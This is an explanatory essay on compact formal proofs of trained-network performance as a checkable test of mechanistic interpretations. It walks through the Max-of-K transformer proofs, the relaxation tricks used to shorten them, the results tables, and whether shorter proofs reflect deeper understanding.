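# Compact Formal Proofs of Neural Network Behavior as Checkable Interpretability

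## What is a compact proof about a neural network, and why would anyone want one?

A compact proof is a mathematical proof that a particular trained neural network achieves at least a certain level of performance on some task, and checking it takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the idea and tried it on small networks. The paper's proofs save computation by relying on an explanation of how the network works, so they also test that explanation. A short proof of a strong claim is evidence that the explanation is good, because a mistaken one would weaken the claim or lengthen the proof.

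### Plausible interpretations and correct ones

A neural network is a long calculation. Training adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the resulting method. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover that method from the weights and the calculation's intermediate values, called activations, and describe it in terms people can follow.

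It is hard for researchers to know when they have explained a network correctly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for circuits, meaning sub-networks that reproduce the behavior on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another, and a researcher who found any one of them would have seen a perfect score. Widening the layers raised these counts, while training one network on several logic gates at once lowered them somewhat. Méloux and colleagues grant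 that large models trained on rich data might have less of this problem, but they want to see that demonstrated.

A further difficulty with language models is that most interpretations of them rely on a stand-in, a second network that imitates part of the model and whose units, called features, are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In one example, the subject of the top features changed from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. They scored the overlap from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (the same 20). For one stand-in on the older model GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym cut the overlap to 0.27 at the worst layer, and a full paraphrase cut it to 0.05. The other stand-ins they tried kept between 0.37 and 0.70 after a single synonym. Some of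 this change comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed on 21% of the one-word swaps. Still, an auditor who read only the labels would have drawn different conclusions from sentences with the same meaning.

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in the field, describes how researchers make the general mistake of treating a match between an explanation and the model's behavior as evidence that the proposed mechanism causes the behavior. Something that only correlates with the real mechanism can match the behavior just as well.

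A compact proof provides a common scale for comparing explanations of a network, though it will not pick the one true explanation out of 45,000. Jason Gross, the lead researcher on the 2024 paper, told the podcast host Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that one can take different explanations of the same network, with the same amount of detail, and see which gives the better result.

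### The parts of a transformer

Most of the work on compact proofs concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, though in toy experiments it may be a number. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second table provides a vector for the token's position in the sequence. Adding the two gives one vector per position. Later parts of the network read these vectors and add to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

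Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention moves information between positions. At each position it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function does this), and adds in a weighted mix of material from those positions. An account of an attention layer therefore has to cover which tokens receive the weight and what the layer copies from them. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of Ladner and Althoff, slightly simplified, one layer takes the residual stream H to H″ in two steps:

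H′ = H + Attention(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

At the end, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the token with the highest logit, so proofs about accuracy must show that the correct token's logit is higher than all the others. MLPs are hard to reason about in this way, and the first compact proofs avoided them by using an attention-only transformer.

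### The theorem and its two-part proof

Every compact proof in the 2024 paper establishes a statement of the same form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D

Here M is the model, t is an input, l is the correct label for it, and D is a probability distribution over labeled inputs. The function f scores the model's output against the label, and E takes the average over D. The formula means that the model's average score is at least b. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues used accuracy and gave every possible input equal probability, so they proved that the model answers at least a fraction b of all possible inputs correctly. Other scores and distributions fit the same form.

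The theorem is about a specific set of weights and a whole distribution of inputs. Classical results in learning theory instead bound what a training procedure will produce, and most neural network verification shows that small changes to a single input do not affect the output.

The proof has two components. The first is the certificate computation C, an ordinary program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is the soundness argument Q, a piece of mathematics showing that for any weights M′ whatsoever,

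C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ]

so that C never returns more than the model's true score. Someone then runs C on the actual weights, and the number that comes out is b. The full proof is Q together with the record of that run. Gross told Filan that his team wrote C in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and worked out Q with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could handle both.

Researchers use their interpretation to decide how C groups inputs and which parts of the network it approximates. But Q holds for any weights, so it does not depend on the interpretation being true. If the researchers have misread the network, C returns a low number that is still a valid bound. An outsider can therefore accept the result without accepting the interpretation.

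Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the work, gives the simplest case. Here C is a short loop that runs the model on every possible input and divides the number of correct answers by the number of inputs. Q is easy because that fraction is the accuracy by definition, and the slide leaves it as an exercise. For one small model, this C returned 0.9973.

### Measuring length and tightness

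Two numbers describe a compact proof. Tightness is the proved bound divided by the model's true score, so a tightness of 1 means that the proof gives away nothing. Proof length is, strictly, the length of Q plus the length of the record of running C. Gross and colleagues drop the first term. Any reasonable Q is much shorter than even the list of the model's weights, and C usually has to read all of those, so the cost of running C swamps everything else. They report this cost as a count of arithmetic operations and also as a growth rate, which shows how fast the count rises as the vocabulary, the input and the model get bigger. (The shortcut assumes a proof system in which checking time is proportional to length. Where that fails, checking time is the thing to measure.)

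Length counts only the work of checking a proof, not the work of finding it, however long that takes. For example, some of the proofs use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces ordered by size. Gross and colleagues count the work of confirming that the pieces are of the right kind and multiply back to the original matrix, because anyone who received the pieces would have to do this. They don't count computing the pieces, the months a researcher spends studying the weights, or the training of any helper network.

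This makes sense if the aim is to measure how far an explanation compresses the network's behavior, or to let a skeptic check a result with little computation. But it leaves out the large amount of work needed to write the proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up on which Gross is a corresponding author, identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and each task as the key bottleneck in scaling up the approach.

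### Brute force, the trivial proof and the line between them

The brute-force proof runs the model on every possible input. Its tightness is exactly 1, but its length is the worst possible. In the first experiment, a small transformer picked out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. That task has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and by Gross's account running them all took a minute or so. Every additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64. For twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ (a billion trillion) times as many as training GPT-3 took.

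The trivial proof, at the other extreme, shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. This is true by definition, so the proof can be written without examining the model. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless.

Moving between the two extremes requires no understanding of the model. If the model is perfect, running it on half of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. Running it on a quarter of the inputs proves at least 25%. Plotting these bounds against the compute needed to check them gives a straight line. If the model makes mistakes, the prover can include only inputs that the model gets right, because the compute used to find them isn't counted. The line then rises to the true accuracy and goes flat.

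That line is the baseline for judging an explanation. The gap between it and the accuracy proved using the explanation measures how much the explanation helped. Running the four-number model on a sixteenth of its inputs, about a million sequences, can guarantee at most 6.25% accuracy. Using an interpretation, Gross and colleagues certified about 95% on average with a case analysis of roughly the same size.

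### Assuming the worst about whatever is unexplained

Every interpretation of a network leaves out some parts, which the researcher believes do not matter. Researchers usually test this belief by ablation, which means replacing those parts with something uninformative and checking whether the model still works. Zero ablation replaces each part with zero, mean ablation with its average value over the data, and resample ablation with the value it takes on another, randomly chosen input. All three give evidence about typical behavior, but none rules out an input on which the omitted parts together make the model's answer wrong.

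In pessimal ablation, the prover replaces the values of the parts of the model that an interpretation leaves out with whichever possible values hurt performance most. If the model still gives the right answer, it also does so with the real values, which cannot be worse. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablations of these omitted parts.

Pessimal ablation is a stricter test than zero or resample ablation. Suppose an interpretation explains why the correct logit leads the next highest by 10 points on a group of inputs, and each of three terms it leaves unexplained can move that lead by up to 3 points in either direction. Zero ablation leaves the lead at 10. Resample ablation usually leaves it near 10 too, because the three terms tend to cancel. Pessimal ablation subtracts all 9 points, leaving a lead of 1, which proves the answer correct for the whole group. With a fourth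 unexplained term of the same size, the worst-case lead drops to −2, and the proof must count the whole group as wrong even if the network gets every input in it right.

Trying the worst value separately for every input would take as much computation as brute force. So the prover works with a much smaller set of artificial inputs, each at least as hard for the model as every real input it stands for. Gross and colleagues call this a relaxation. Interpretation helps the prover choose a good relaxation, because someone who knows which details don't affect the network's output can group inputs that differ only in those details.

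### Two reasons to want such a proof

Gross gave Filan two reasons for wanting proofs. One is that a proof covers every input, including odd ones that no tester would think to try. Taken alone, this reason is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem is about an average, which a random sample of inputs can estimate well with little computation. Filan made a related objection, that someone who fears rare disasters cares about the worst cases and has little use for an overall accuracy rate. Gross replied that the proofs already split the inputs into cases and bound the worst result within each, so a user can put more weight on the dangerous cases, or require that no input fail, without changing the proof strategy. He conceded that the bounds might then be much worse. This matters because a 95% accuracy bound allows one input in twenty to fail, and a rare catastrophic input could easily be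 among the failures.

His other reason is about automation. If AI systems produce interpretations in bulk, people will need a way to score them, and a strong optimizer will exploit any flaw in the scoring (Goodhart's law). Gross's example was OpenAI's project in which one language model labeled the neurons of another. He called it cool work, then asked how far anyone should trust that the neurons do what the labels say.

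More recent work on automated interpretation supports his view. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system with human experts on six published circuit analyses. The system looked competitive, but language models may have memorized or guessed the published answers, and the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents with stronger underlying models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but struggled to test them.

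Existing scores for interpretations mostly measure faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the slides from a February 2024 talk by Gross, points out that "I ran the model on every input" is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Causal scrubbing, a well-known ablation test, has the same problem because it counts the whole network as an excellent explanation of itself. Penalizing length fixes this problem, and a very short explanation with little connection to the network fails on tightness. Even a true summary such as "it computes the maximum" gets no credit until someone shows, with little computation, that these particular weights compute the maximum. A system that optimizes both length and tightness has no obvious way to fake them, provided that Q is correct and someone has actually run C.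 Whether short, tight proofs always amount to what people would call understanding still has to be tested by experiment.

The project began with the first motive and drifted to the second. Gross, who had earlier worked on verifying the encryption code behind secure web connections, told Filan that the wish for proofs about networks came first and then "sort of morphed" into a way of grading explanations. His reason was practical: proofs about networks are very hard to get, whereas the lessons about which parts of a network resist explanation are useful straight away. The February 2024 slides catch the change midway, with "guarantees" in the title and proof size "as a metric" in the subtitle. (They also offer a humbler origin. Gross had seen a write-up by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on how a small network learns modular arithmetic, and thought it was cool.)

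The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the project. Its founder, Paul Christiano, gave the project its initial support and advised it loosely. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the center's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, so that understanding a network's internals could help rule out dangerous behavior in unforeseen situations. ARC did not expect strict proofs to work for large networks in the long run, but backed them as a step toward less strict methods.

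## How is such a proof built for a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers?

Formal verification takes so much effort that people have verified very few large programs, none of them close to the size of a modern transformer. Gross and colleagues therefore chose the simplest setting they could to test whether anyone can reason formally about a trained model with less computation than brute force takes. In their task, Max-of-K, the model reads K whole numbers and has to output the largest. Most of the work used K = 4, the longest sequence for which they could still run every possible input and so measure the exact accuracy.

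### A very small transformer

The model has one layer, one attention head (a single copy of the attention mechanism) and no MLP. Each number from 0 to 63 becomes a vector with 32 entries, and the model has about 8,300 weights. The model outputs its answer at the last position, so a proof needs to cover only the attention from that position to the four numbers, including its own.

Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and took under an hour on an ordinary processor. The team repeated it with 151 random seeds, each producing a model with different weights. On average, a model is right on 99.92% of all inputs and wrong on around 13,000 of the 16.8 million. The training sequences were far too few for memorization to explain that accuracy, so the weights should contain a rule that a researcher can find.

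### Multiplying the model out

Apart from the softmax, this model uses only matrix multiplication and addition, so a researcher can expand it into separate terms, as one expands brackets in algebra.

Write E(t) for the embedding of the number t, and P_i for the vector that belongs to position i. The vector at position i starts out as

h_i = E(t_i) + P_i

The attention head has four 32-by-32 matrices, called query, key, value and output, or W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The last position gives position i the score

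s_i = (h_last W_Q) · (h_i W_K) / √32

The softmax turns the four scores into weights, α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j). Attention adds the weighted mix of h_i W_V W_O to the vector at the last position, and the unembedding matrix U converts the total into logits:

logits = Σ α_i (h_i W_V W_O U) + h_last U

In this formula, the QK circuit computes the scores that determine where attention goes. The OV circuit, h_i W_V W_O U, gives the effect on the logits of attending to position i. The direct path, h_last U, carries the last position's vector to the output, bypassing attention.

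Each h_i is itself a sum of a number part and a position part, so the expansion can go one step further. Gross and colleagues move the average position vector into the number part, which leaves only small deviations from the average in the position part. The whole model then comes down to five tables, which anyone can compute from the weights without running a single input:

| Table | Size | Contents |
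|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | Attention score that each possible last number gives to each number |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | Change in that score from position to position |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | Effect on each logit of attending fully to each number |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | Change in that effect from position to position |
| EU | 64 × 64 | Direct contribution of the last number to each logit |

The names show which matrices go into each product. The five tables and the softmax together reproduce the model's logits exactly.

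### Attend to large numbers and copy them

The interpretation comes from examining the tables' contents. Singular value decomposition splits the EQKE table into simple pieces, each a single column multiplied by a single row. A matrix that needs only one such piece has rank one. Averaged over the 151 models, the largest piece of EQKE has size 7,800 and the next largest has size 13, so the table is very nearly rank one.

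The column in that main piece has an entry for every possible last number, all close to 1/8, so the last number makes almost no difference to where the attention goes. The row has an entry for every number that could receive attention, and the entries rise steadily with the size of the number. Increasing the number by 1 adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4 because the softmax exponentiates scores. A 30 therefore gets around 480 times as much attention as a 25 in the same sequence, but only about 3.4 times as much as a 29.

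EVOU has large values on its diagonal, so attending to a number mainly raises the logit of that same number. The other entries are on average about 22 points lower. Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, where another entry in the row is higher than the diagonal one. This hardly affects accuracy, since it matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

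The remaining tables contribute little. Setting EQKP to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. PVOU is also negligible, and entries in EU are typically about 2.5 in size, which is small compared with the 22-point gaps in EVOU. So the model finds the maximum by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to.

Many interpretability studies would end about here, but a proof must cover every input, including those where the two largest numbers are neighbors and attention is split between them. It must also account for the small tables, even if they matter little on average.

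### The brute-force proof

The brute-force strategy uses none of this and runs the model on each of the 64⁴ sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations by the paper's count and gives the exact accuracy, which is 0.9992 on average.

### The cubic proof and its pure sequences

To shorten the proof, the prover has to cover many sequences with one check. Gross and colleagues do this with "pure sequences", which contain at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other number smaller than the maximum.

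The sequence 17, 5, 42, 30 has maximum 42 and last number 30. Replacing the 5 with 17 gives the pure sequence 17, 17, 42, 30, and replacing the 17 with 5 gives 5, 5, 42, 30. By the key theorem, if the model passes a slightly stricter test on both pure sequences, it is also right on the original. The paper proves this by showing that the original's score always lies between the scores of the two pure sequences.

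A little algebra shows why. Keep the maximum m and the last number fixed, and pick some wrong answer w. The model errs in favor of w if w's logit is higher than m's. Let v(t) be the amount by which attending to the number t favors w over m, which is a difference between two entries in EVOU. Let c be the amount by which the direct path and the worst position favor w. Then w's lead over m is at most the weighted average of v over the four positions, plus c. The attention weights all share the same positive denominator, so multiplying by it does not change the sign of this quantity. The quantity is positive exactly when

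Σ exp(b_i) · exp(a(t_i)) · (v(t_i) + c) > 0

where a(t) is the attention score for the number t, and b_i is the small adjustment for position i.

The sum now has a separate term for each position. Suppose we fill the free positions (those that hold neither the maximum nor the last number) with numbers from the original sequence, chosen to make the sum as large as possible. The factor exp(b_i) is positive and does not depend on the number, so the same number gives the largest term at every free position, and repeating it maximizes the sum. Therefore, if the sum stays small enough for every pure sequence, in which one number fills all the free positions, it also does for every mixture.

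The paper calls this property the convexity of softmax. The theorem works because it accounts for which attention weights the model can actually produce. A prover who relied only on the fact that a weighted average lies between its smallest and largest values would have to allow for the model putting all of its attention on the worst number. The model would then ignore the maximum and get the answer wrong, so the bound would be 0%.

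Order still matters slightly, because of the two position tables. For EQKP, checking two arrangements is enough, one with the copies of the smaller number in the positions that attention weights most and one with them in the positions it weights least. For PVOU, the proof assumes that all attention goes to the worst position. This is impossible in practice, but the table's entries are so small that the assumption weakens the bound only a little.

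The certificate computation then counts sequences. Suppose the maximum is 42, the last number is 30, and the other two numbers are both below 42. Each of those two has 42 candidate values, and the maximum can be in any of the first 3 positions, so there are 3 × 42², or 5,292, sequences. The program tests the 42 pure cases. If 40 of the candidates pass, it counts 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences as correct and the other 492 as wrong, even though the model may get many of them right.

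There are at most about 64³ × 4, or one million, cases, and the 64³ is why the proof is called "cubic". Excluding combinations in which some number is larger than the supposed maximum leaves about 179,000 cases, roughly 1% of the number of possible sequences. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% on average and, by the paper's count, takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force.

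This proof uses little of the interpretation, only the split into paths and the fact that order hardly matters. It does not use the finding that attention grows with the size of the number, because the program still looks up every attention score separately.

### Getting below the cube of the vocabulary

Checking every combination of a maximum, a last number and a third number is manageable with a vocabulary of 64, but doubling the vocabulary multiplies the work by eight. A proof that takes less computation has to avoid checking them all. Gross and colleagues reduce the work in several ways, and these do require knowing how the model works.

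One way to reduce the work is to choose a gap g and treat all numbers at least g below the maximum as a single group. The prover assumes that every number in the group pushes the model toward a wrong answer as strongly as any member could. If the model still picks the maximum under this assumption, the prover counts as correct every sequence whose other numbers are in the group or equal to the maximum. If any number is below the maximum by less than g, the prover counts the sequence as wrong.

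Figures from the model that the team studied most closely show why this can succeed. Full attention to the maximum typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while full attention to a smaller number can put a wrong answer about 43 points ahead in the worst case. Let A be the share of attention that goes to the maximum. Leaving aside the direct path and the position terms, the wrong answer's lead is then at most

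−7 × A + 43 × (1 − A)

Suppose the other three numbers are all g below the maximum, and each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its relative attention by 3.4. With g = 1, the maximum gets only 53% of the attention and the worst-case lead is +16, so the check fails. It also fails with g = 2, where the lead is +3. With g = 3, the maximum gets 93% of the attention and the lead falls to −3.6, which leaves some room for the terms left out. With g = 4, the lead is −6.0. Beyond a modest gap, it no longer matters much which smaller numbers are in the sequence.

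The team found that gaps between 1 and 5 usually suffice, and that relying on them gives up about 6.9% of sequences. (The obvious way of searching for the right gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only the work of confirming the finished list counts toward proof length.)

Handling the paths separately also reduces the computation. The OV circuit's contribution from the maximum depends on which number is the maximum, and the direct path's contribution depends on the last number. Combining the two for every pair of numbers and every possible wrong answer takes 64³ additions. The prover can instead find the worst direct contribution once for each wrong answer, then add it to the entry for each maximum, which takes on the order of 64² steps. This can weaken the bound, because the worst direct contribution may come from a last number that could never occur with that maximum.

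Finally, the prover can avoid writing out EQKE and EU in full. Both are products of matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the main computations left. EQKE is nearly rank one, so its rank-one part holds almost all the information about attention. The checker computes this part exactly and needs only a quick bound on the rest. The same approach works for EU.

Each of these shortcuts replaces exact values with worst cases, and doing this carelessly reduces the bound to almost nothing. Two algebraic tricks recover much of the loss.

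### The mean+diff trick

Suppose a prover wants the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. Minimizing each function separately and adding the results is easy and gives a valid lower bound. The bound is often very loose, though, because f may reach its minimum at one value of y and g at another.

For example, let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, whatever x is. Let g be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The lowest possible sum is 0 + 9 when y = 0 and 10 − 1 when y = 1, so the true minimum is 9. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 for f (at y = 0) and −1 for g (at y = 1). Their total, −1, is below the true minimum because it uses a different value of y for each function.

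The trick is to split g into its average over z, written ḡ(y), and the difference from that average:

min (f + g) ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

In the example, ḡ is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, so f + ḡ is always 10. The difference g − ḡ is never below −1. Adding the two minimums gives 9, the exact answer, without the prover having to consider x and z together. If each variable can take 64 values, the number of combinations to check drops from about 262,000 to about 8,000.

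The inequality holds for any f and g, but it gives a good bound only if g changes little with z. A prover who understands how the model works can choose which variable to average over. The Max-of-K proofs average over the last number because the attention pattern and the direct path hardly depend on it. Averaging over something important would still give a true bound, but it could be worse than the bound without the trick. For this model, the trick raises the accuracy guaranteed by the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

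### The max row-diff trick

The other trick bounds the leftovers from the rank-one approximations. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a softmax's output, and the model's answer depends only on which logit is highest. So the prover only needs to know how far apart two entries in the same row of the leftovers can be.

The leftover is a product of matrices, and the aim is to limit the spread within its rows without carrying out the multiplication. For a row vector a and a matrix B, Gross and colleagues use the inequality

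max over i, j of [(aB)_i − (aB)_j] ≤ Σ_k |a_k| · max over i, j of (B_ki − B_kj)

The right-hand side multiplies the spread of each row of B by the size of the matching entry in a, then adds up the results. The checker computes the spreads once and reuses them for every row vector. For a 64-by-32 matrix times a 32-by-64 matrix, this takes about 4,000 steps, compared with 131,000 multiplications for the full product.

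The bound is loose whenever the differences between columns cancel across the rows of B. For example, if a is (1, 1) and the rows of B are (2, 0) and (0, 2), then aB is (2, 2), which has a spread of 0. Each row of B has a spread of 2, so the bound is 4. The bound is too high because it uses the worst pair of columns for each row separately, while the actual spread depends on a single pair shared by all rows.

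Even so, the max row-diff trick does far better than the standard alternative, which limits the leftover by its largest singular value. For the QK circuit, using the trick instead raises the guaranteed accuracy from 28.4% to 67.5%. For the direct path, it raises the guarantee from 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, to 63.3%. Those few sequences are probably ones that repeat one number four times, which the program checks separately.

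For a product of several matrices, the prover can apply the inequality repeatedly, so that the checker never multiplies two full matrices. The computation needed for the QK circuit and the direct path then grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the embedding. The paper calls these versions of the proof quadratic. They require the least computation in theory but give the weakest useful bounds, because worst-case errors compound from one matrix to the next.

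### What the strategies achieve

Gross and colleagues built 102 strategies, including the brute-force and cubic proofs. The other hundred combine ten ways of limiting the leftover in the attention scores with five ways of handling the direct path, each combination with or without the mean+diff trick. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with v for the vocabulary size (64), d for the vector width (32) and k for the sequence length (4). The figures come from the final version of the paper, and some earlier accounts give higher bounds.

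| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | vᵏ⁺¹kd |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | v³k² |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | v²k² + v²d |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | v²k² + v²d |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 2²² | v²k² + vd² + v²d |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d |
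| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |

The step from brute force to the cubic proof offers by far the best trade-off, cutting the work by a factor of millions while lowering the proven accuracy by less than five points. The next step cuts the work by a further factor of about 16 but lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points. The gaps can explain only part of that loss, since they alone exclude about 6.9% of sequences from the proof. Most of the rest presumably comes from handling the paths separately and assuming the worst case for each.

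Below the basic sub-cubic proof, the bounds keep falling while the operation counts hardly move. One of the low-rank strategies even takes more operations than the proof it is meant to improve on. With such small matrices, the overhead of checking a decomposition cancels out what it saves, so the advantage of these strategies lies in how their cost would grow with a larger vocabulary and wider vectors. Even there the gain is limited, because every strategy still multiplies out EVOU in full. That is the v²d term that appears in all of the sub-cubic rows. The team found no cheap way to limit the copying step, and they tie this to a gap in their understanding of how the weights carry it out. (They also count the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained, and find that this number tends to fall as the proofs get shorter.)

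The cubic proof or brute force is enough if the only goal is a strong guarantee for this particular model. The weaker proofs are mainly useful for testing how much of the computation an explanation can replace.

### Other seeds and longer sequences

The team worked out the interpretation on one model, then ran the same proof strategies on all 151. They didn't have to write new proofs because the soundness arguments hold for any weights. The bounds vary little between models, with a standard deviation of under 1 point for the cubic proof and about 3 points for the basic sub-cubic one. This is consistent with the team's finding that all of the models use much the same mechanism.

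They then trained another 604 models, 151 for each of four variations on the task, with sequences of up to 20 numbers and in one case a vocabulary of 128:

| Numbers in sequence | Vocabulary | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Quadratic bound (QK and direct path) | Operations, cubic | Operations, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.283 | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.335 | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
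| 10 | 64 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.390 | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.384 | 2³¹ | 2⁹⁶ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.321 | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

For 20 numbers, brute force is infeasible, but the cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% on average and runs in under two minutes. The computation it needs grows only with the square of the sequence length, because a pure sequence has at most three distinct numbers however long it is. The cubic bound weakens by about 7 points between 4 numbers and 20, and the basic sub-cubic bound weakens by twice as much. The quadratic bound, however, is higher for each of the harder tasks than for the original one.

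For sequences longer than four numbers, nobody can compute the true accuracy exactly, so the team sampled sequences and got estimates ranging from 99.5% to 99.9%. The tightness of these bounds is therefore also an estimate, but the bounds themselves still cover every possible sequence.

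## Does a shorter proof show a deeper understanding?

Grading explanations by proof length only makes sense if short proofs and understanding go together. Gross and colleagues claim that a prover has to understand a model to write a short proof with a useful bound, and that anyone who studies such a proof learns something about how the model works. Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that finding proofs of a reasonable size is "understanding-complete". The phrase comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if anyone who can solve it can also solve every other problem in the class. If Gross is right, any search that finds short, tight proofs has to include the work of understanding the network.

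### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To test whether shorter proofs show deeper understanding, we need a measure of understanding other than proof length. The team uses unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behavior fully if the proof's structural assumptions were true. They sort the pieces of a proof into white boxes, whose structure they use, and black boxes, which they treat as arbitrary functions and have to look up one value at a time. A black box that takes a whole number from 0 to 63 and returns two real numbers has 2 × 64 = 128 free parameters. The unexplained dimensionality is the sum of the free parameters of all the black boxes.

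The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box that returns 64 logits for each of 64⁴ possible sequences, which gives 64⁵ free parameters, or 2³⁰ (about a billion). The cubic proof splits the model into its five tables but treats their contents as arbitrary. The tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs also use facts about what is in the tables, for example that attention hardly depends on the last number, which lowers the count to 2¹² or 2¹³. If the sequence had twenty numbers instead of four, the brute-force count would rise to 2¹²⁶, while the cubic count would stay at about 2¹⁴ because only the two small position tables would grow.

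These counts depend heavily on where the prover draws the boxes. The model has only about 8,300 weights, so listing them would determine its behavior with fewer free parameters than the cubic proof leaves open. Brute force still scores 2³⁰ because the argument doesn't use the weights, even though the prover has them all. The measure therefore reflects how much structure an argument uses, which is related to, but distinct from, how much the prover knows.

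### Three clusters of proofs

The number of unexplained dimensions does fall as proofs get shorter. Gross and colleagues call the correlation "suggestive", which seems right, because nearly all of it comes from the distances between three clusters. Brute force and the cubic proof are each their own cluster, and they differ hugely in both length and unexplained dimensions. The other 100 strategies form the third cluster, and within it the correlation nearly disappears. For example, the low-rank QK proof leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the basic sub-cubic proof, but it takes roughly twice as many operations.

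Some of the correlation also follows from the definitions. Unexplained dimensionality counts the values a checker has to look up one by one, and these lookups are a large part of the work that proof length measures. For brute force, the growth rate vᵏ⁺¹kd is the unexplained dimensionality, vᵏ⁺¹, times the work needed for each value, kd.

A further problem is that the same team wrote all 102 strategies after working out how the model finds the maximum. Their results can show that understanding helps a prover, but not that short proofs *require* it. To show that, someone would have to try hard to find short, tight proofs without interpreting the model and fail, or prove that no such proofs exist.

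### What the team needed to know and what it learned

The places where the team could not shorten the proofs are better evidence, because they matched gaps in the team's understanding, as with the copying step. Gross told Filan that in later work on modular addition, too, whenever he could not shorten a proof further, he looked more closely and found that he did not understand that part of the network after all.

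But the proofs needed surprisingly little understanding. According to Gross, getting from brute force to the cubic proof takes one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. That number happens to be the maximum, and the proof treats everything else as error. Most of the other insights Gross and colleagues used were of the form "the model varies more along this axis than along that one". They needed something like an account of how the model attends to larger numbers only when they set a limit on proof length that was too tight for multiplying out the attention table.

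Even then, the proofs left out much of what the team knew about the model. Attention scores rise almost linearly with the size of the number, which is about the first thing a person would mention when describing the model, but none of the proofs uses this fact. The team notes in a footnote that the length limits did not require this level of analysis, so an automated search for compact proofs should not be expected to provide it. Measuring understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound can therefore miss true, simple facts about a network that improve neither.

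The proofs taught real but modest lessons about the model. Replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changes the bound, so the direct path hardly depends on the last number. The team also ran many strategies on the same model to see which gave the tightest bound. For instance, if subtracting the average over last numbers improves the bound on the direct path, the embedding has a sizable component that all numbers share and that the unembedding does not filter out.

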